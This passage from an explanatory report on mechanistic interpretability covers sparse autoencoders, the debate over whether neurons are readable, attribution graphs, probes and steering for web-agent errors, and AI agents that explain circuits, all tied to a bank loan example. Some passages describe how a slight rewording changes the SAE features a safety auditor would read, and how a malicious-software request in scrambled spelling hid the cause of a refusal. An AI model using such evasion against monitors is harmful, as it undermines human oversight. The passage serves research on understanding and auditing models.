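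The penalty can also distort what an SAE learns. Suppose the bank lends mostly to poultry farmers, so missed payments and chickens often come up together. In the plane with three directions, the SAE could describe the pair with two features of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn one combined direction and describe the same point with a single feature of strength 1, at a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favors the combined feature, even though the model that the SAE is supposed to describe stores the two separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two related faults. In splitting, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some cases from a general one, so a feature for missed payments might not activate when the text mentions a missed mortgage payment.

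SAEs also rebuild the activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated the damage by replacing the original vector in the model with the rebuilt one. With the best SAEs of the time in a single layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting prediction quality into computing power is difficult to do well, but accepted the general point. Researchers can add the leftover error back in to recover the original activations, but that part of the explanation then has no label.

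In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that detectors built from SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a linear probe, a simple formula fitted directly to the activations. They did especially badly on kinds of messages that were missing from the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress. However, a probe needs labelled examples of a known target, so these results are weaker evidence of how useful SAEs are for finding something nobody thought to look for.

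A more basic worry is that an SAE can produce plausible features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several other methods can also give convincing explanations of such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because their statistics did not correct for the number of regions tested. SAEs may find features in random networks because text itself contains many rare, separable patterns, which survive a pass through random layers. A readable feature therefore does not by itself prove that the model learned or uses it.

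### The same meaning in different words

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether a model's SAE features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In one of their examples, the strongest features described growing a pathogen, and a safety auditor reading them would have blocked the request. After a slight rewording, the strongest features described workplace culture.

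The researchers took the 20 most active features before and after each change and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The score ranges from 0 for sets with no shared features to 1 for identical sets. The table gives the average scores across layers, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence paraphrased |
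|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18 of 20) | 0.54 (14 of 20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 (16 of 20) | 0.44 (12 of 20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (16 of 20) | 0.42 (12 of 20) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 (13 of 20) | 0.20 (7 of 20) |

Transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, showed a similar drop. The figures are also upper limits, because a rewording the researchers did not try may do more damage.

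Only part of this instability comes from the SAE. GPT-2's own prediction for the next token changed in 21% of the one-word cases, so the model itself sometimes processed the sentence differently. A dictionary synonym may also fit the context poorly, and a feature for a particular word should switch off when that word disappears. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 to withstand such changes. This cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording, which they attributed to GPT-2 itself. All the models are small by current standards, and the SAE features of the four newer ones held up better than GPT-2's. An auditor who relied on the top features would still need to check several wordings of the same request.

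### The case that networks are already readable

The evidence so far rests on the assumption that neurons are too tangled to read directly. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this assumption was a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects.

That evidence included a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

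Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers had since developed for other reasons. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and used the same data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. They did not mix unrelated things, as they should have if lack of room forced networks into superposition.

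For language models, Cammarata bases a rough estimate on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Earlier figures were far lower. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

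Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it arbitrary. Cammarata says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included the number partly because early readers wanted one, and he asks readers to treat it as a broad indication.

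A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's average penalty rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. From a description alone, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles the target. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The researchers accept that some neurons are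 polysemantic.

Other groups reached compatible results with different methods. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B produce a plural verb in a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars". They replaced the activations of all other neurons with average values and checked whether the model still gave "have" a higher probability than "has". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of this preference, and replacing only those neurons' activations with averages removed most of it. SAE features did no better than neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had examined the combined output of each feedforward layer instead of the individual neurons, which made the sets of parts they found about a hundred times larger.

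Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of cases. A neuron may therefore represent several concepts and still be easy to interpret in any one answer, because the context determines which concept it adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

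### Replies to Cammarata

The main published reply so far concerns how many neurons an explanation would have to include. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in the average penalty. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
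|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also questions the figure for the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues had left the expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% with a different way of ranking the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before they reached the experts. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has one main job, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90% claim.

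In a second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. People most need explanations when the input is unusual, such as a malicious prompt, nonsense or a pattern the model has to learn on the spot. testingthewaters proposes judging any explanation of a neuron or an output by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

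Contrary evidence also comes from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which reports that in the image classifier AlexNet, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata's argument about outdated architectures may apply to it too.

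From the evidence so far, Cammarata seems right that researchers gave up on neurons too early, at least for strong activations on ordinary text. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits with adjustable thresholds. Even if it were 100%, it would still be unclear how an engineer gets from readable neurons to the reason for an answer.

### From readable parts to a reason

Suppose that 10,000 neurons affect the gap between "rejected" and "approved" in the loan answer, and that each has an accurate label. (The numbers are invented.) Half of them push towards "rejected" by a total of 20.0, and the other half push towards "approved" by 20.5, leaving a gap of 0.5 in favour of "approved". The average push is only about 0.004, so no single neuron determines the answer. The labels make the numbers readable, but the bank still has a list of 10,000 of them.

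The engineer could sort the neurons into groups that the applicant could understand. Those about payment history might add 3.1 towards "rejected", those about employment might take away 2.4, and those about the wording of the prompt another 1.2. But the result depends on how the engineer draws the groups, and some neurons will not fit. A neuron that is active only when a file mentions both missed payments and a stable job belongs to both the payment and employment groups or to neither. The bank's tests on the prompt suggested that such interactions exist, since the job mattered more when the file also mentioned missed payments.

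The size of the list also depends on the question. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model preserve nearly all its predictions, including its grammar and spelling. The roughly 200 in Llama 3.1 8B account only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb in sentences built from a template. Explaining why a model wrote "rejected" rather than "approved" also concerns a single choice, so it may take far fewer than 286,000 neurons. It probably takes more than 200, because assessing an applicant is more complex than applying one grammar rule.

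Correct labels for two parts of a network also need not predict what the parts do together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each pushed a model towards a different task when added to its activations. Their sum pushed it towards a third, unrelated task. Another vector produced four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary neurons combine in this way, but an explanation of the loan answer would still have to pass a direct test of the parts in combination.

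### Models built to be readable

Developers can also try to prevent the tangle during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

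The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed every part that a task didn't need. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. Its whole circuit has nine connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
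2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Later in the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

This explains both the parts and how they combine. A second circuit shows that such an explanation can predict a model's failures. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability whose circuits nobody had analyzed.

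*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually. The fraction is far smaller in dense models, where the same weight can serve many circuits in different ways.

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models, which contain these readable circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They have had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Each circuit they examined by hand took about a day of work. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts of the model. The researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing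 a readable part of the sparse model would produce the matching change in the dense one. This worked in two simple cases, more strongly for quotation marks than for the choice between a colon and a new line.

The company Guide Labs accepts a less complete explanation in return for a much more capable model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with 8 billion parameters that splits its final vector into about 33,000 concepts with labels chosen in advance, about 100,000 concepts learned during training, and a remainder. The logits are sums of contributions from these parts, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a word's logit. On new text, the concepts supplied over 84% of the contributions, and removing the remainder changed the results on several benchmarks only slightly.

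The loss in capability is modest but hard to measure precisely. Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, and those with it predicted text slightly worse, by a constant margin, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2 and LLaDA 8B averaged 61.8, each with about twice the training compute, while Llama 3 8B averaged 60.0 with about 16 times as much. All of these models are far behind the best models of late 2026.

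A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* suspects that rewarding a model for matching the labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern, because the concepts feed directly into the logits. But a concept labelled "credit risk" could still carry other information that helps prediction, and most of the concepts have no label chosen by people. Guide Labs calls the model "not a fully transparent model". For the loan answer, the model could list how much each concept added to the logit of "rejected", but the layers that turn "missed two payments" into those concepts are an ordinary transformer, as hard to read as any other.

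## Can the computation behind a single word be traced?

Researchers with access to a model's internals can trace part of the computation behind a single word, most successfully when the prompt is short and simple. One method, activation patching, copies a value from one run of the model into another to test whether it affects the output. Another, the attribution graph, maps how features affect each other between the prompt and the next token.

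### Copying a value between two runs

Suppose the bank wants to know where in the network the missed payments affect the loan answer. An engineer writes a second version of the prompt in which the applicant "made all payments" instead of "missed two payments". The engineer then measures the gap between the two main logits, "rejected" minus "approved", in three runs. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The engineer runs the original prompt and saves every activation. The gap is −0.5.
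2. The engineer runs the clean version. The gap is −2.8.
3. The engineer runs the clean version again, but at layer 20 replaces the vector at the word "payments" with the one saved from the original prompt. The gap is now −1.2.

share restored = (−1.2 − (−2.8)) / (−0.5 − (−2.8)) = 1.6 / 2.3 ≈ 0.70

That one vector restores about 70% of the effect of the missed payments. If the engineer copies the vector at "stable" instead and the gap stays at −2.8, that vector makes no difference to this comparison. The engineer can repeat the test at every layer and position to follow the information from "payments" to the end of the prompt.

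The two prompts have to line up token by token, so that every vector in one run has a counterpart in the other. If no such pair exists, researchers can add random noise to part of the prompt and then restore the original values one at a time.

Patching shows where information matters but not what it represents. The vector at "payments" could represent a poor payment record or just the presence of the word "missed". Patching also takes many runs, because a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 15 tokens has 1,200 vectors to test, not counting individual attention heads and neurons. Gradients can estimate many of these effects at once, though less accurately.

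### Building a readable stand-in for the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make attribution graphs, which add the missing meanings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The output alone doesn't show whether the model does the same or whether training linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

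The work starts long before anyone enters the prompt, with the training of a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds a vector at one point in the model. A transcoder instead imitates a step of the computation. It reads what goes into a feedforward layer and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer and all later ones:

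a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feedforward layer. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The transcoder is trained similarly to an SAE, but the penalty for an active feature levels off as the feature gets stronger, so training favors a few strong features.

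The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. Its normalised error is 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. Some of its features respond to mentions of Texas, and others raise the logit of a particular word, such as "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics chip, but anyone can then use it for every prompt.

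The researchers next build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every feedforward layer. They leave the attention layers unchanged. If the transcoder were perfect, the replacement would always give the same answer as the original. In the main test, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. This figure comes from a small research model with 18 layers, not from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy ones. The two models disagree partly because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one.

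A stand-in that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study. For the Dallas prompt, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real output of each feedforward layer at each token. They then add this difference, the error term, to the transcoder's output as a constant. If the real value is 1.00 and the transcoder gives 0.80, the error term is 0.20. The corrected model produces exactly the original's logits, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder computes them the same way.

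The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed. At each position, attention takes the same share of information from "Dallas", "capital" and every other token as it did in the original run, even if the features change. They also fix the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors. Doubling an active feature then doubles its direct effect on every later feature that takes it as input. The features' thresholds are the only steps that don't follow this rule.

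### Tracing "Austin" back to "Dallas"

The software can now calculate how much each feature contributed to any later one, or to a logit:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two.

The weight combines all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The contributions to a feature add up to its activation, as long as the total exceeds the threshold. The table shows a much smaller version of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers and related features combined.

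| Contribution to | "Dallas" | "capital" | Texas | Say a capital | Say "Austin" | Error terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.4 | – | – | – | – | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Say a capital | – | 2.0 | – | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| Say "Austin" | – | – | 2.4 | 1.4 | – | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Logit of "Austin" | 0.5 | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A real graph is far larger. The prompt has about 10 tokens, so around 2,350 features would be active, and there can be millions of connections between them. To decide what to keep, the software calculates each feature's influence on the logit through every possible path. It converts each row into shares of its total, ignoring minus signs, then multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. In the table, the Texas features supply 0.9 of the logit's 5.0 directly, a share of 0.18. They also supply 2.4 of the 4.4 that activates "say 'Austin'",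 which supplies 2.2 of the 5.0. This path adds 0.24, for a total influence of 0.42.

The software then removes the least influential features and connections. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes (features, tokens and error terms) about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Heavier pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues score completeness from 0 to 1 by how much of the important input comes from parts that the graph explains. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

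People do the next step by hand, reading texts that activate each feature, labeling it, and grouping features that play the same part in this answer. For example, a feature that is active in texts about law and government in Texas goes in the Texas group, because only the state matters for this prompt.

Grouping is necessary because transcoder features can split into narrower ones, as SAE features do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. The labels can also be wrong. In the addition case, the researchers could check each feature against every possible sum, and they found several mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. Pafla and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake the concepts they supply in labels for the model's own.

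The finished graph shows that the "Dallas" features activate the Texas group, and that the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", skipping the Texas group. The graph therefore supports both guesses about the model, that it works out the answer in two steps and that it uses a shortcut.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the same features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas group became less active, the group for capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital.

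In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features for capitals presumably support "Sacramento" as much as "Austin", so they explain why the model named a capital, while the Texas features explain why it named Austin.

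These tests have some weaknesses. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, probably because the features the researchers found carry only part of the mechanism, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead. The method also guarantees some of the effects, because it forces the direct effects in the earliest layers to match the graph. Changes in the model's output are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

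### How often it works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, which they say is hard to quantify, and the examples they published are successes. The estimate is separate from the replacement model's 50% agreement with the original model. Each graph uses a corrected version that always agrees with the original, but the graph can still be impossible to understand.

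A trained person can identify the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing takes more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per token, an answer of 500 tokens would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

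Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected stand-in. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. A claim about two neighbouring steps is therefore safer than one about a long chain.

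The graph also depends on the choice of transcoder. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph shorter and easier to read. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph leaves it out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the fidelity of such replacements to the original model among the field's open problems.

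### What a graph leaves out

Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. In some cases, the missing part is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" showed only that features for the letter B had promoted it. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened through attention. Similarly, a graph for "rejected" might show that information from "missed two payments" reached the last position, but not why attention took so much from there and so little from "stable job".

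Researchers could trace attention scores back to pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. With 235 active features at each position, each pair of tokens has about 55,000 feature pairs. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic published an update on this problem in April 2025 and have since studied a new kind of transcoder that uses a sparse mixture of linear transformations.

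Error terms hide another part of the computation. They feed into features, but nothing in the graph feeds into them, so a path traced back to one stops there. In the invented Dallas table, about a third of the influence on "Austin" starts in error terms. The proportion was similar in a real graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", where 61% of the influence led back to the words of the prompt.

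Unusual prompts can make this much worse. One user message asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. People are especially likely to want explanations for prompts like this. A graph that uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder would avoid these errors. Ameisen and colleagues got worse results with neurons, but they kept only the strongly active ones. More recent evidence that neurons are readable makes this option more attractive.

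Graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in chats. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and these features led the model to reply that it couldn't say. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". A standard graph for that word would not include the suppressed features, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had been active.

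The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the two prompts. When they activated the features for known answers in the question about Batkin, the model said that he plays chess. The same mechanism may explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers strongly suppressed them. But the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

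Finally, a graph covers a single token and treats all the text before it as given. It can still show that the token depends on a plan the model formed earlier. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such plans in about half of the poems they studied. A graph for "rejected" might likewise reveal a plan, but it would not explain the paragraph of reasons that follows.

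In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that applies the method to popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It computes a graph and lets the user set features to any value to see how the output changes. The bank could use it on its own server if someone has trained transcoders for its model.

### A failure that researchers could correct but not explain

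Many AI systems now work as agents, which take a series of actions, so the output to explain may be one step in a long task. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a common agent mistake, choosing an action that isn't available. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, where it had to choose each action from a list in the prompt of those available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, though it could have clicked a link called "Shop".

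The researchers could predict these mistakes fairly well with a linear probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUC was 0.80, which means it gives a randomly chosen invalid action a higher risk score than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

The researchers also used the probes to correct mistakes. A probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and they pushed the activations along such a direction as the model began to name the page element it would use. This corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If these rates held for all the actions in the study, the share of invalid ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

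Finding the responsible parts of the network was much harder. The researchers tried many combinations of strengthening some attention heads and weakening some feedforward layers. The best combination tripled the output of all the heads in layer 22 and halved the output of feedforward layers 22 to 24. It corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. Making a single feedforward layer ten times stronger produced invalid actions, but they were meaningless strings of characters, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes the model normally invents.

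Activation patching gave a partial answer. The researchers added noise to different parts of the prompt and measured the probability of the word "Search". Noise in the list of actions reduced it to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67, so the list clearly mattered. Restoring the whole running vector in the last layer brought back 0.36 of the lost probability, but by then the model has almost finished. Restoring a single attention layer brought back at most 0.08, and a single feedforward layer at most 0.07.

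Patching normally relies on matched pairs of prompts, which were hard to construct here. In a question about a landmark, a researcher can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and see the answer change from Paris to Rome. On a website, each step has its own page and history. Aghzal and colleagues removed the model's chosen valid action from the list, but the model then produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases. After one different step, the two runs were on different pages and no longer comparable. The source of the information also varied, because in half of the valid steps the model had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history even when the list was unreadable.

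Predicting or correcting an output therefore requires much less than explaining it. The bank could train a probe to predict rejections and find a vector that turns them into approvals, and still be unable to tell the applicant whether the missed payments counted against them. The steering results show that activity along the chosen direction affects whether an action is valid, but not what produced that activity or what the direction represents. When the researchers changed the list of actions from a data format called JSON to a numbered list, the probe performed much worse and steering lost much of its effect. The direction apparently depended on the list's format as well as the mistake.

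The California experiment gives us more than this, because the researchers had identified an intermediate step before they intervened and could use it to predict the new word. For the web agent, nobody has identified the steps that lead from a page without a search box to an attempt to use one. The study covers one small model from 2024 and relies on patching, probes and an SAE, so it is only indirect evidence about what attribution graphs could achieve. Aghzal and colleagues note that others have begun developing attribution methods for whole responses, but that methods for failures spread over several steps are still scarce.

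### Letting AI agents do the explaining

Since labelling and testing take people hours, researchers have tried giving this work to AI agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues present an agent called HYVE. It receives a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) and must work out what each component does. It observes a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by intervention. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times.

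To check the answers, Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they already knew. They used 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Other researchers had made these by converting short programs into network weights, then retraining the networks to make the weights look more natural. One program reads a list of letters and calculates what fraction so far are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component of its circuit detects each "x", and another computes the running fraction. The table shows how well HYVE did with four language models.

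| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores for the type of component are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are closer to what people want from an explanation, but even the best model's descriptions were far from reliable.

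The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fit their observations. Most failures came later, when an agent designed a test that covered only part of its proposal or wrote code that didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. All four models are weaker than the best of late 2026, and better models should make fewer coding errors.

An agent can also describe a circuit's task correctly without testing how the circuit works. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HYVE did with the same language model. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An explanation produced this way may be correct about what the circuit does, but it offers no evidence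 about how the circuit does it.

The researchers also tried HYVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B that help add three numbers, or had seemed to in earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. In all these tests, the agents started with a circuit that people or other software had already found. To explain the loan answer, an agent would first have to find the relevant components among everything else active when the model wrote "rejected".

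## Can a model's internal states be translated into plain language?

A model's internal states can be translated into plain language only in part, and the translations often contain mistakes. Several methods turn the numbers inside a model into words that a person can read immediately, whereas an attribution graph takes hours of labelling and grouping. The words are more reliable about the general subject of a computation than about its details. They also describe what a state contains, which may have little to do with why the model gave its answer.

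All these methods need internal access, because they start from a vector of activations, usually from the residual stream.

### Reading the answer before it is finished

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. It takes the last set of weights, which normally turns the final vector into logits, and applies it to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. In the loan example, an engineer might do this at layer 60 of 80 and find "rejected", "denied" and "risk" at the top of the list. (The reading is invented.)

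Translating internal states into plain language works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the running vector and there is little left to add by then. In early layers the translations are mostly nonsense, because the network uses different directions there for the same ideas.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the logit lens "often brittle" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make that layer's reading match the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

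But matching the final prediction is an odd goal for someone who wants to see the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when a model has to work something out without writing it down. Given the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens might show "Austin" at a layer where the engineer hoped to find "Texas".

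### The Jacobian lens

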